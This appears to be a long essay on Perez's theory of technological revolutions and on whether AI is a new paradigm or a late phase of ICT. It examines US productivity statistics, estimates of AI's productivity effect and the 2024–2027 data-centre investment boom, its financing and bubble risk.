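Perez's forecasts for the ICT revolution are the closest thing to a test of the scheme on events that came after it. The 2002 book came out after the dot-com crash, and Wladawsky-Berger recounts that the technology analyst Ben Thompson admired it for presenting the internet, at a gloomy time, as part of a natural transition to a golden age. Roehner thought the economy had already reached synergy, the first phase of deployment.

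After the crash of 2008, the introduction to strategy+business' discussion with Perez, *Are We on the Verge of a New Golden Age*, suggested that the malaise that began in 2007 might soon end if leaders acted together. By 2017 Perez was describing the technology boom of the 1990s and the credit boom of the 2000s as one "double bubble". Axios' *A theory of cycles suggests a new golden economic age* (2017) reported that Perez wanted governments to step in and start the golden age. Perez (2021), in *A Sustainable Golden Age Could Lie Ahead*, still placed the golden age in the future.

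The golden age that Perez predicted has still not arrived. In August 2025 Perez told an Irish Times columnist, "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash", and added that a burst AI bubble could cause still greater upheaval. Two crashes have failed to bring a golden age, and Perez is waiting for a third. *The Research Project and the Book*, which describes Perez's current work, acknowledges that the process has lasted much longer this time. It leaves open whether the ICT revolution is at its turning point, in deployment or even exhausted.

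Perez set out the reasons for the delay in a 2022 article. As Curry summarises them, three concern the revolution itself:

- It changes mental work, where earlier revolutions mainly changed manual work.
- It is global, which makes it more complex.
- Its main infrastructure, the internet, arrived late.

The other three concern its setting: the power of global finance, the rise of China, and leaders who stay in office into their 70s and 80s.

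According to Digital Economy Dispatch's *Why is Digital Transformation Taking So Long?* (2022), Perez calls the separation of finance from production "the most acute impediment" to a golden age. In her scheme, a crash should shift the lead from finance to production. After the recent crises, however, governments kept existing arrangements going by putting public money into banks and other institutions. Private investors chased returns in assets such as cryptocurrency. The prices of shares and property rose with little connection to production, so their owners grew richer while people living on salaries fell behind.

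This is a plausible account of why inequality has lasted, but Curry doubts that it explains a delay. He thinks deployment did happen, but the owners of the technology did not share the gains with workers. He notes that earlier deployment periods were not golden for everyone either. The one that ended in 1829 brought wage suppression and unrest, and the steel age had extreme inequality and violent strikes. Political reform came at the end of these periods, with the Great Reform Act of 1832 in Britain and the Liberal government's welfare reforms from 1906. On this view, the prosperity after 1945, which Perez expects the ICT revolution to repeat, was the exception. Curry also finds that China fits the scheme well, since Alibaba and Tencent started just before the dot-com crash and grew with the Chinese internet.

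Battelle writes in *Is AI the "Big Bang" or Merely a "Turning Point"?* that he and most other observers of the technology industry had assumed that deployment was well under way. He now leans towards Perez's view, and suggests that AI could be the turning point if it lets the whole of society use the data that the internet has collected. This would preserve Perez's sequence, but Perez uses "turning point" to mean a crisis and a set of reforms, not a technology.

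### Could the scheme be shown wrong?

Perez and Murray Leach defend the rival schemes by arguing that each answers its own question. That defence does not cover forecasts, and Perez's scheme makes several. In 2017 Perez wrote that a turning point lasts "anywhere from two to thirteen years or more". By December 2026, 26 years had passed since the first crash and 18 since the second. The words "or more" keep the estimate from being contradicted, but they also mean it makes no firm prediction.

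The scheme's dependence on politics also makes it harder to refute. Perez has always said that a golden age requires governments to act, so if no golden age comes, the theory may still be right and governments may have failed to act. A golden age that arrived without reform or without a preceding crash would count against the theory.

AI provides a sharper test of Perez's theory, which holds that a new revolution comes together only when the previous one has exhausted its potential. If AI acquires its own infrastructure and way of organising firms before ICT has reached its golden age, either that rule or her dating of ICT must be wrong. Perez could avoid this conclusion by treating the new infrastructure and organisation as further stages of ICT, so the test works only if scholars agree beforehand on what would count as a separate paradigm.

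They could also agree on a deadline for the ICT golden age to begin. Doubling Perez's thirteen years and counting from the 2008 crash would put it at 2034.

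## What the productivity statistics show

Governments publish productivity figures several times a year, so economists need not wait until 2034 for evidence. Electricity and computers both took decades to raise measured productivity, so a quick jump in the figures may be a sign that AI belongs to the late phase of the information revolution rather than the start of a new one.

### Electric motors and computers

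According to Devine (1983), steam engines supplied around 80 per cent of the power that drove machinery in American factories in 1900. By 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor, motors supplied about 78 per cent. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) similarly reports that electricity's share of manufacturing power rose from 10 to 80 per cent between 1900 and 1930.

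For most of that time productivity hardly responded. David and Wright (1999) found in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so the cause probably affected nearly all factories.

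David and Wright attribute the delay mainly to old factories, whose owners lost money if they scrapped a working steam plant. Factories rebuilt around a separate motor for each machine became common only in the 1920s, after electricity had become cheaper and investment had picked up. By then mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers new reasons to keep workers longer and use them better, so electricity does not explain all of the productivity growth in the 1920s.

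Computers followed a similar course. In 1987, sixteen years after the microprocessor, the American economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see "the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American labour productivity growth rose around 1995 from about 1.5 per cent a year to nearly 3 per cent, then slowed again after about 2004. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (2026) points out that much of the improvement came from retailers that used computers to reorganise deliveries and stock.

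Productivity surged about 35 years after the first factory motor and about 24 years after the microprocessor. If AI followed the slower timetable from the launch of ChatGPT, its surge would begin in the late 2050s. The faster timetable would put it around 2046, or 2036 if the revolution began with deep learning in 2012.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, attribute such delays partly to measurement problems. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to retrain its staff, redesign its procedures and develop new products. This work has lasting value, as a new machine does, but national statistics mostly do not count it as investment.

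Suppose 100 workers make 100 units of goods a year. For two years the firm moves ten of them from production to redesigning the work around a new technology. In the third year they return to production. The technology now makes each worker 5 per cent more productive, and the new procedures add another 3 units a year.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning | Goods made | Measured productivity | Actual productivity |
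|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 onwards | 100 | 0 | 108 | 108 | 105 |

Statisticians divide the goods by all 100 workers. In the first two years they don't count the value of the redesign, so measured productivity falls by a tenth. From the third year they attribute 3 units to efficiency that are the return on the earlier work. Measured productivity rises by 20 per cent in that year, although the actual gain is 5 per cent. On a graph, the gap between measured and actual productivity dips and then rises, roughly in a J shape.

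For growth in total factor productivity, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive the size of the error:

actual growth − measured growth = (*v* − 1) × *s* × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

Here *s* is investment in the new technology as a share of output, and *v* is the total value firms create for each dollar of recorded investment, including the value that statisticians miss. If firms do two dollars' worth of unrecorded work for each recorded dollar, *v* is 3. With *v* at 3, if investment is 1 per cent of output and grows by 30 per cent a year while the capital stock grows by 5 per cent, measured growth is half a percentage point too low. Once investment grows more slowly than the capital stock, measured growth is too high.

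"The Productivity J-Curve" uses share prices to estimate how much unrecorded investment firms have made in reorganising, on the reasoning that investors will pay more for a firm that has already reorganised. Adjusting for the investment connected with research, software and computer hardware puts American total factor productivity 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. Software accounted for more of the effect than hardware. The paper judged the effect of AI to be small but growing.

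This method would be risky to apply to AI today. If a stock-market boom pushes technology shares above what the firms are worth, the excess looks the same as valuable reorganisation.

The theory also makes weak productivity hard to interpret, because the cause could be either a technology that needs a great deal of reorganisation, which depresses the figures at first, or a disappointing technology that fails to raise them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, which they associate with Gordon. Data on individual firms could help to separate the two, because the J-curve implies that the firms reorganising most should have lower measured productivity for a while than similar firms that leave their work unchanged.

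### American productivity in 2025 and 2026

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics released its first estimate of labour productivity for the third quarter of 2026 on 5 November. It estimated that productivity in non-farm businesses grew at an annualised rate of 3.6 per cent in the quarter and rose 2.1 per cent from a year earlier (Times of Oman, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). Output rose at a rate of 3.7 per cent, while hours worked barely changed.

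On 8 December the bureau raised the quarterly figure to 4.9 per cent and the figure for the year to 2.4 per cent, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). But manufacturing productivity fell 0.5 per cent, also annualised, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Jumps 4.9% in Third Quarter 2026* (2026).

An annualised rate is how much productivity would grow in a year if one quarter's pace continued. During the third quarter alone, output per hour rose by about 1.2 per cent. The annualised rates for the last four quarters were 1.8, 0.8, 2.1 and 4.9 per cent, which average to the 2.4 per cent that Reuters reports for the year.

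That is slightly above the long-run average and clearly above the 1.5 per cent of 2007–2019. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the long-run average at 2.1 per cent a year since 1947. That period includes the post-war boom, so matching its average is a respectable result.

Total factor productivity, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes only once a year, looks weaker. The bureau's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) puts growth at 0.8 per cent in 2025, down from 1.5 per cent in 2024.

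| Period | Labour productivity, growth per year | Total factor productivity, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–2025 | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 0.8% |

These figures cover private businesses outside farming. Both measures have grown faster since 2019 than in the previous twelve years, but neither has matched its pace of the early 2000s. The recovery began three years before ChatGPT was released. Growth in total factor productivity slowed in both 2024 and 2025, while more firms were adopting AI.

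Fleming (2026) is more optimistic in *Q1 2026*, which smooths out short-term swings in labour productivity and estimates an underlying trend of 2.5 per cent a year, the best since the revival of 1997 to 2005. However, such estimates are least reliable for the most recent quarters, because the next few results can still change them.

### Revisions, business conditions and capital

The bureau often revises its first estimates. It initially put growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.8 per cent, and less than three weeks later FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026) reported a revision to 1.8 per cent. The first estimate for the third quarter of 2025 was 4.9 per cent, the same as the revised figure for 2026, and two much weaker quarters followed. In 2026 the bureau raised its second-quarter figure from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent. It also revises annual figures, and raised its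 2024 estimate for total factor productivity in private business from 1.3 to 1.5 per cent nine months after publishing it.

Business conditions also affect productivity. A hotel that goes from half full to nearly full with the same receptionists has higher output per hour, even though nobody has learned to do anything better. Some economists therefore adjust total factor productivity for how intensively firms use their staff and equipment. *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth*, by the investment firm GSFM, notes that the San Francisco Fed's adjusted measure suggested in the spring of 2026 that productivity growth was slowing.

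GSFM adds that spending on AI raises output while requiring little labour, so it can raise output per hour before anyone uses the new data centres. Hours of work were unusually flat in this period. Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, describes both job creation and labour-force growth as near zero in 2025. Some of that may be undercounting. Fleming suggests that the records used to correct the employment figures miss unauthorised immigrants who are still working. If so, the official figures understate hours and overstate productivity.

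Extra capital per hour of work contributed 0.9 percentage points to labour productivity growth in 2025. Total factor productivity contributed 0.8 points, and a more skilled and experienced workforce contributed 0.4 points. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website, concludes that capital spending, including on AI, raised labour productivity more in 2025 than efficiency gains did.

However, the two contributions were nearly equal, and capital had contributed more in 2024, at 1.1 points. The slowdown in labour productivity between the two years came mostly from total factor productivity. The detailed figures for capital end in 2024, when computers and other information equipment were adding less to the capital stock than the year before, so they do not yet include most of the AI building boom.

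### Acemoglu's estimate of 2024

The statistics do not divide productivity growth by cause, so economists estimate AI's contribution separately. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, gives the best-known estimate. It uses a standard rule of growth accounting. If a technology cuts costs in a small part of the economy, total factor productivity rises by that part's share of the economy multiplied by the percentage saving in costs.

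1. AI could do or help with about 20 per cent of tasks, weighted by the wages that firms pay for them.
2. Within ten years firms would find AI worth using for about 23 per cent of those tasks, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks.
3. AI would cut labour costs by about 27 per cent in those tasks. Labour is a little over half of their total cost, so the total would fall by about 15 per cent.

Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 15 per cent gives a gain of about 0.7 per cent over the decade, or 0.07 per cent a year. An effect that small would be undetectable in official statistics.

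The method remains useful, but its inputs are out of date. The 27 per cent is an average from two early studies, of ChatGPT as a writing aid and of a customer-support assistant built on the older GPT-3 model. The 23 per cent came from a study of computer vision. Because the method multiplies its inputs together, modest changes to each one make a large difference. Suppose AI could affect 40 per cent of tasks, firms used it for half of those, and AI halved the labour cost of the tasks it was used for. The gain would then be about 5.7 per cent over ten years, eight times Acemoglu's figure.

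The calculation also covers only existing tasks that become cheaper. Supporters of the break-in-pattern reading expect the largest effect to come from faster research, which the formula largely leaves out, so they could accept all of Acemoglu's arithmetic and still expect productivity growth to accelerate.

### What workers, firms and industries report

Surveys now allow a rough estimate of AI's effect on productivity that does not depend on forecasts. Economists at the St. Louis Fed found that 43 per cent of American workers used AI on the job in early 2026, and that they used it during 5.2 per cent of all working hours, according to TechInformed. If AI made those hours 30 per cent more productive, total output would be about 1.6 per cent higher. Over the three years since ChatGPT appeared, that would be about half a percentage point a year, equal to most of the 0.7-point improvement on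 the 2007–2019 growth rate.

This estimate is close to an upper limit at that level of use, unless AI raises productivity by much more than 30 per cent. It assumes that workers turned all the time they saved into extra output and had not used AI before ChatGPT. But it also implies that AI may already have raised productivity by more than Acemoglu expected for the whole decade.

Most managers have not noticed a productivity gain from AI. Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and co-authors surveyed firms in four countries, including the United States and Britain, and found that around 70 per cent used AI. More than 80 per cent of firms saw no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years, according to *NBER Study Finds "No Productivity Impact" from AI So Far* (2026). The executives surveyed used AI for about an hour and a half a week on average, and a quarter did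 not use it at all.

Managers could easily miss a gain of 1 or 2 per cent among changes in prices, staff and orders, so their answers are good evidence against large gains in most firms but not against small ones. Slashdot's *Where's The Evidence That AI Increases Productivity?* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, likewise saw no sign of AI in figures on employment, productivity or inflation.

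To avoid relying on managers' impressions, the Kansas City Fed (2026) compared productivity in each industry with Census Bureau figures on AI use. Output per hour has risen since the third quarter of 2022, about when generative AI tools appeared, but a few industries produced most of the improvement, and differences in AI use explained little of it. Measuring from 2022 also makes the trend look stronger, because productivity was weak that year. An Atlanta Fed working paper is somewhat more favourable. It reports gains that varied by sector and forecasts that they will strengthen in 2026, especially in finance and high-skill services.

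Fleming thinks the technology sector is making an important contribution to the recovery in productivity. In the S&P 500 index of large American companies, half of the technology firms had built AI deeply into their business processes in 2025, but fewer than 6 per cent of the others had. The technology firms also started earlier, with 15 per cent having already done so in 2021.

The Census Bureau's estimate of the share of firms using AI rose from 10 per cent in October 2025 to 19.8 per cent in late April 2026. Part of the rise comes from a change in the survey question. Between those dates, the bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI to produce goods and services and began asking whether they used it in any business function.

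### From faster tasks to higher output

Studies of single tasks have found much larger gains than these surveys suggest. In a study published in 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave about 450 professionals short writing assignments and let a random half use ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users took about 40 per cent less time, and graders rated their work 18 per cent higher. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained around twice as much.

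In a 2025 experiment, the research group METR gave sixteen experienced programmers 246 tasks in software projects they knew well and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. Today's systems often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current tools. But the programmers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. Surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them may contain errors of the same size.

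Even a large productivity gain in one task can add little to the national figures. Suppose accountants spend a fifth of their week drafting reports and AI halves the drafting time. An accountant who uses AI saves a tenth of the week. If half of all accountants use it, the profession saves a twentieth of its time, and if accountants work 2 per cent of the country's hours, the economy saves 0.1 per cent of its hours.

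Some of the time saved may never become output. A report finished on Tuesday instead of Thursday is worth little more if the partner who must approve it is away until Friday, which is the weak-link problem on a small scale. The accountant may go home earlier, or may spend the time writing a better report, but statisticians have trouble measuring quality in services. A firm gains fully only when it reorganises to take on more clients or employ fewer people, and reorganising takes up staff time first, as in the J-curve.

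These losses will shrink as AI systems take over whole jobs instead of single steps. If an agent gathers the figures, drafts the report and checks it, far less of the time saved is lost between steps.

### Which reading do the figures favour?

The J-curve depends on the cost of reorganising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that if firms did not have to change their processes, a general-purpose technology would raise output immediately and in ways that are easy to measure. A technology that works with existing equipment and habits should therefore produce quick gains. A chatbot that runs in an ordinary browser and speeds up an existing job is one example, and the late-phase reading sees AI as this kind of technology.

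A new paradigm should raise productivity only after a lag, because firms must first discard ways of working that are still profitable. If later research traced most of the strong 2026 figures to AI, the gains would have come four years after ChatGPT, compared with 24 years for the microprocessor and 35 for the electric motor. Supporters of the new-paradigm reading would have to explain why firms could reorganise so much faster this time, or date the start of the revolution to 2012 or earlier. Such quick gains would be easier to reconcile with the view of Colin, who expects AI to improve the efficiency of an existing system.

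Weak productivity figures would not settle the question either, because they are consistent with both a new paradigm and an overrated technology. Figures could stay weak for decades under a new paradigm, and in Galor's theory growth stays steady until AI can innovate without people. In *The AI Moment?*, Daly (2026), president of the San Francisco Fed, similarly called AI's effect on productivity uncertain and said that transformations take time.

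AI may also have little to do with the recent improvement. Firms spent the 2010s moving to cloud computing and the pandemic years learning to work remotely, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that unrecorded investment connected with software was still distorting the productivity figures in 2017. The faster growth since 2019 could be a delayed effect of those changes. If so, it is evidence about the ICT revolution, and Perez could count it as an early sign of deployment, although growth is only at its long-run average, well short of a golden age.

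The breadth and duration of an acceleration in productivity would be more informative than its size in any one year. Nearly every branch of manufacturing improved in the 1920s, and a similarly broad rise led by firms that had rebuilt their operations around AI would support the new-paradigm reading. A burst that faded after about ten years, as the one that began in 1995 did, would better fit the late-phase reading. The break-in-pattern reading, at least in its strong form, implies that the growth rate would keep rising.

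Korinek expects the value of labour to fall once machines can do all human work, so labour's share of output may be relevant to the break-in-pattern reading. The share was 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the bureau's first estimate, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But it was falling long before language models, and it can also fall when a few very profitable companies grow faster than the rest.

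For now, the best evidence for a J-curve would be firms whose measured productivity fell while they moved staff from current work to redesigning the business around AI. Most managers in Yotzov's survey saw no effect in either direction, and executives who use AI for an hour and a half a week have probably not begun that redesign.

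## What the investment boom shows

Most managers have yet to redesign their firms around AI, but its suppliers are building as if customers will soon use far more of it. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, together expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on long-lived assets in 2026, mainly data centres and the chips inside them.

In Perez's scheme, speculative finance drives the installation of a new technology, and the profits of established firms pay for much of its deployment. The source of AI investment is therefore better evidence than its size for whether AI is a new paradigm or the late phase of the information revolution.

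### Spending from 2024 to 2027

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the four companies' capital spending forecasts, which totalled about $640 billion as of January 2026. The companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. An article in *The Irish Times* had expected them to spend $750 billion over 2025 and 2026, but they will spend nearly that much in 2026 alone.

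| Year | Capital expenditure | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $250 billion | 0.9% |
| 2025 | $364 billion expected | 1.2% |
| 2026 | $720–740 billion planned | 2.3% |
| 2027 | about $1 trillion, on Fitzgerald's guess | 2.9% |

The percentages assume that gross domestic product (GDP) was $29 trillion in 2024 and will be $34 trillion in 2027. The 2025 figure, from the business blog Digital Tonto, is probably too low, because Fitzgerald's growth rate implies that the four companies spent about $114 billion in that year's third quarter. None of the four has given a total for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase.

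Other estimates are similar. The investment adviser Alhambra Partners puts AI spending in 2026 at 2 to 2.5 per cent of American GDP. The financial historian Liaquat Ahamed, writing in Fortune (2026), adds Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and some start-ups to the four, and expects spending of $800 billion to $1 trillion a year for the next few years.

These shares exaggerate the boom's direct effect on the American economy, because the companies also build abroad and import much of their equipment. In addition, about a third of Amazon's spending in the third quarter went to businesses other than its cloud division. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), counts only investment inside the United States. It puts spending on data centres and chip factories at 1 per cent of GDP in mid-2025.

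### Railways, electricity and telecoms

Aldasoro and colleagues compared AI with earlier booms by how much yearly investment rose as a share of GDP. For Britain's railways in the 1840s, the Croatian news site Advance gives the peak level of investment instead of the rise, but the gap between the railways and AI is too wide for this slight difference to matter much.

| Boom | Yearly investment as a share of national income |
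|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | about 7% at the peak |
| Japanese commercial property, 1984–1991 | rose by more than 5 points |
| Australian mining, 2005–2012 | rose by more than 5 points |
| American computers, software and telecoms, 1994–2000 | rose by about 2 points |
| American shale oil, to the mid-2010s | rose by about 1 point |
| AI in the United States, to mid-2025 | rose by about 1 point |

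By Fitzgerald's company figures, AI spending rose by about 1.4 percentage points of GDP between 2024 and 2026. If it reached $1 trillion in 2027, the rise since 2024 would be 2 points. The telecoms and computing boom took six years to rise as much. But matching investment in the British railways would take about $2.2 trillion a year, three times what the four companies plan to spend in 2026.

Investment in electrification is hard to put on the same scale because utilities built the power stations, factory owners bought the motors, households paid for their own wiring, and the work took decades.

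The booms also differ in how long their assets last. Many railway investors lost their money, but the lines kept carrying trains. American telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than anyone needed, and many went bankrupt, but customers were using all of it by 2010. AI's assets wear out sooner. Alphabet put about 65 per cent of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026 into servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. If demand took ten years to catch up, as it did with fibre, most of this equipment would be obsolete, though the buildings and their power supply would still be useful.

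### From cash flow to debt

At the start of 2026, it was reasonable to say that established firms were paying for the boom. In *The AI Bubble Question*, the technology analyst Bajarin (2026) argued that the large cloud companies were production capital in Perez's sense because they were investing cash from two decades of profitable internet business. In Perez's scheme, crashes begin when speculators sell, but these companies could accept poor returns for years. Bajarin concluded that the boom might lack the mechanism that causes a crash.

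Since then the companies have had less free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital expenditure. Fitzgerald reports that the four companies' combined total fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Alphabet and Meta also spent more than they earned in the third quarter.

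Debt has filled part of the gap. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit (loans made directly to companies by investment funds) to AI companies rose from almost nothing to more than $200 billion by the end of 2025, nearly 8 per cent of all private credit. The funds charged AI companies about the same interest as other borrowers, which suggests that they saw only average risk. Share prices, however, implied extraordinary profits. Aldasoro and colleagues infer that either the lenders or the shareholders are wrong, but both could be right, because a lender gains nothing extra if a borrower becomes very successful.

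Some obligations do not appear on balance sheets. The European Central Bank (ECB) counted more than $4 trillion of such AI commitments by large technology companies, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Meta, for example, owns a fifth of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas. It will pay a fifth of their expected $41 billion cost, and other investors must provide the remaining $33 billion or so. Meta avoids much of the initial cost but will pay rent on the buildings for years, starting in 2028 and 2029.

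A second concern is circular financing. A BIS report summarised by Quartz (2026) describes deals in which chipmakers and cloud companies buy stakes in AI developers, which then commit to buying chips or computing power from them. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer that spends the money on its chips, the chipmaker records $10 billion of sales and owns part of the developer, but no outside customer has paid for anything. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such deals make the real demand for AI hard to judge. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports that Nvidia, the largest chipmaker, has invested in its customers and backed their data-centre loans, and now promises to be "disciplined and selective" about it.

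Bajarin listed growing reliance on borrowed money among the signs that AI was in an installation period heading for a crash. By that test, the events of 2026 support either the new-paradigm reading or Perez's view that the ICT revolution has not yet reached deployment. But borrowing is not the same as speculating. A manufacturer that borrows to build a factory is still production capital, and the managers of Amazon and Microsoft still decide what to build. Most private credit funds also lock up their investors' money for four to eight years, so they are slow to leave.

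Bajarin thought AI was most likely a new technology funded by the winners of the previous era. This fits the evidence better than either of Perez's two phases, so the source of the money is a weaker guide to the phase than her scheme suggests. Bajarin expected this combination to bring falling prices, consolidation and disappointing returns rather than a sudden stop.

### AI revenue and the cost of data centres

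Whether the boom can last depends largely on what customers pay. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026). By November its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $81 billion (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, 2026), up from $14 billion in February. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

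Neither company yet covers its costs. OpenAI reportedly had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, on revenue of $10 billion. Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the same quarter as its growth slowed and its costs jumped (Nolan, 2026). It has also committed to spend nearly $900 billion, about eleven times its annualised revenue.

Together the two developers take in about $131 billion a year, less than a fifth of the $730 billion the four large companies are spending in 2026. But a data centre earns money for years, so its cost should be spread over its life. If all the 2026 spending had Alphabet's mix of assets, with servers lasting six years and buildings twenty, it would cost about $92 billion a year, before power, staff and interest. Another $1 trillion in 2027 would add about $126 billion a year.

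In *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, written for the newsletter Exponential View, Warren and Gildea (2026) estimate that AI infrastructure revenue is 143 per cent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. Revenue could fall by about 30 per cent before it failed to cover that cost. They consider this the main difference between AI and the booms that ended badly, in which building outpaced demand from paying customers.

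The estimate covers only data centres already in service. Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue must grow by 64 per cent a year, making it about 2.7 times as large, to pay for those that companies have committed to build over the next two years. Microsoft's cloud revenue grew by 48 per cent in its latest quarter, and Google's more than doubled. Amazon believes its cloud business can grow by more than 40 per cent a year in 2027 and 2028. These figures include ordinary cloud services, so AI revenue may be growing faster. Companies can also cancel chip orders before delivery if demand disappoints.

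The revenue may be less secure than the 143 per cent suggests, because AI developers are among the largest customers for this infrastructure and pay part of their bills with investors' money. If investors stopped funding them, some of that revenue would disappear. The data centres are nevertheless in use. Microsoft still reports more demand than it can supply, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue more than doubled in a year to $115.8 billion.

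### Two estimates of overbuilding

Firms can also build too much when demand is strong. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, models AI as a contest in which a few winners take most of the market. Each firm's gain from spending more comes partly at its rivals' expense, so the firms together spend more than the technology is worth to society.

A simpler textbook contest shows why. Suppose firms compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. With two firms, each does best by spending $25 billion. With four, each does best by spending $18.75 billion, so total spending rises from $50 billion to $75 billion even though the market is the same size.

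Using company accounts and published deals, Rungcharoenkitkul estimates that firms are investing about 1.5 times the efficient amount. If that holds for the four companies' 2026 plans, about $240 billion of the $730 billion is excess. If customers buy little more when prices fall, investment is about three times the efficient amount, and extra capacity mostly pushes prices down. The model also implies that larger booms end in deeper busts. AI chips have few other uses, so firms that must sell them quickly get low prices, and heavy debts make the losses worse.

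All of this assumes that a few firms will win most of the market. The race would be less wasteful if many developers can sell similar AI models at a profit, or if the economic model leaves out some of AI's benefits to other industries, such as inventions that cheaper AI makes possible. Those benefits are central to the idea of a general-purpose technology and are hard to measure in advance.

Historical evidence gives a rougher estimate that does not rely on a model of competition. William Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that required large physical construction. Three in four ended in a bust, with share prices falling by a median of 58 per cent within three years of their peak. As in the booms that failed, investors in AI can buy shares in companies that do little else, and outsiders are financing much of the construction, often with debt.

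A base rate of three in four is a reasonable starting point for AI, but it may be too high. Historians are more likely to remember a boom that ended in disaster than one that faded quietly, and researchers decide in hindsight what counts as a boom. The rate also does not show which reading of AI is correct, because Gildea's busts include British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s, neither of which began a revolution in Perez's sense.

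### Crashes early and late in a surge

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Nvidia lost 47.5 per cent of its value between 6 October and 20 November, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 17.9 per cent. Anthropic's share offering on 19 November, the largest ever, did not stop the fall. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned over a scandal, interest rates were high, and voters in the American midterm elections had backed limits on building data centres. Shares rebounded after Nvidia reinstated its chief executive on 23 November.

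Croucher suggests that investors were judging how companies pay for AI rather than the technology itself. This is plausible because Nvidia's sales were still growing quickly, but the fall had several causes, so it is poor evidence for any single explanation.

Valuations in the AI boom were less extreme than in the dot-com boom, at least up to March 2026. *AI Boom or Bubble?* (Defend, Lepetit and Roncalli, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Amundi, compares AI shares up to that month with technology, media and telecoms shares in the 1990s. AI shares peaked at 38.2 per cent of the S&P 500 index, against 44.8 per cent for the earlier group in February 2000. They rose more steadily, without the explosive rise in valuations typical of a late bubble. But the AI group had only about 45 companies, half as many as in 2000, so trouble at one company now matters more.

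Perez told the Financial Times in 2025 that she had never seen a golden age come without a crash. She said a burst AI bubble could cause "gigantic instability" because capital markets now favor speculation in assets such as crypto over productive investment, and because global debt is more than three times the world's yearly output. On this view, a crash may be necessary for a golden age but does not guarantee one.

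The opposing view, which Bajarin sets out, is that the dot-com crash of 2000 and the financial crisis of 2008 already moved the ICT revolution into deployment. If so, companies are buying AI because it works, and the infrastructure is what a mature technology needs. Bajarin attributes this interpretation to Perez, who places AI within the ICT revolution but does not think deployment has begun.

The counter-view is right that the internet spread widely after 2000, as one would expect in deployment. The reforms fit it less well. In Perez's scheme, a crash is supposed to shift the lead from finance to production, but governments rescued the financial system in 2008 without making that shift. The counter-view also does not explain why a deployment period would include a speculative boom this large. Bajarin argued in January that the boom was not speculative, because the builders were spending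 their own money, but his argument has weakened as they have borrowed more.

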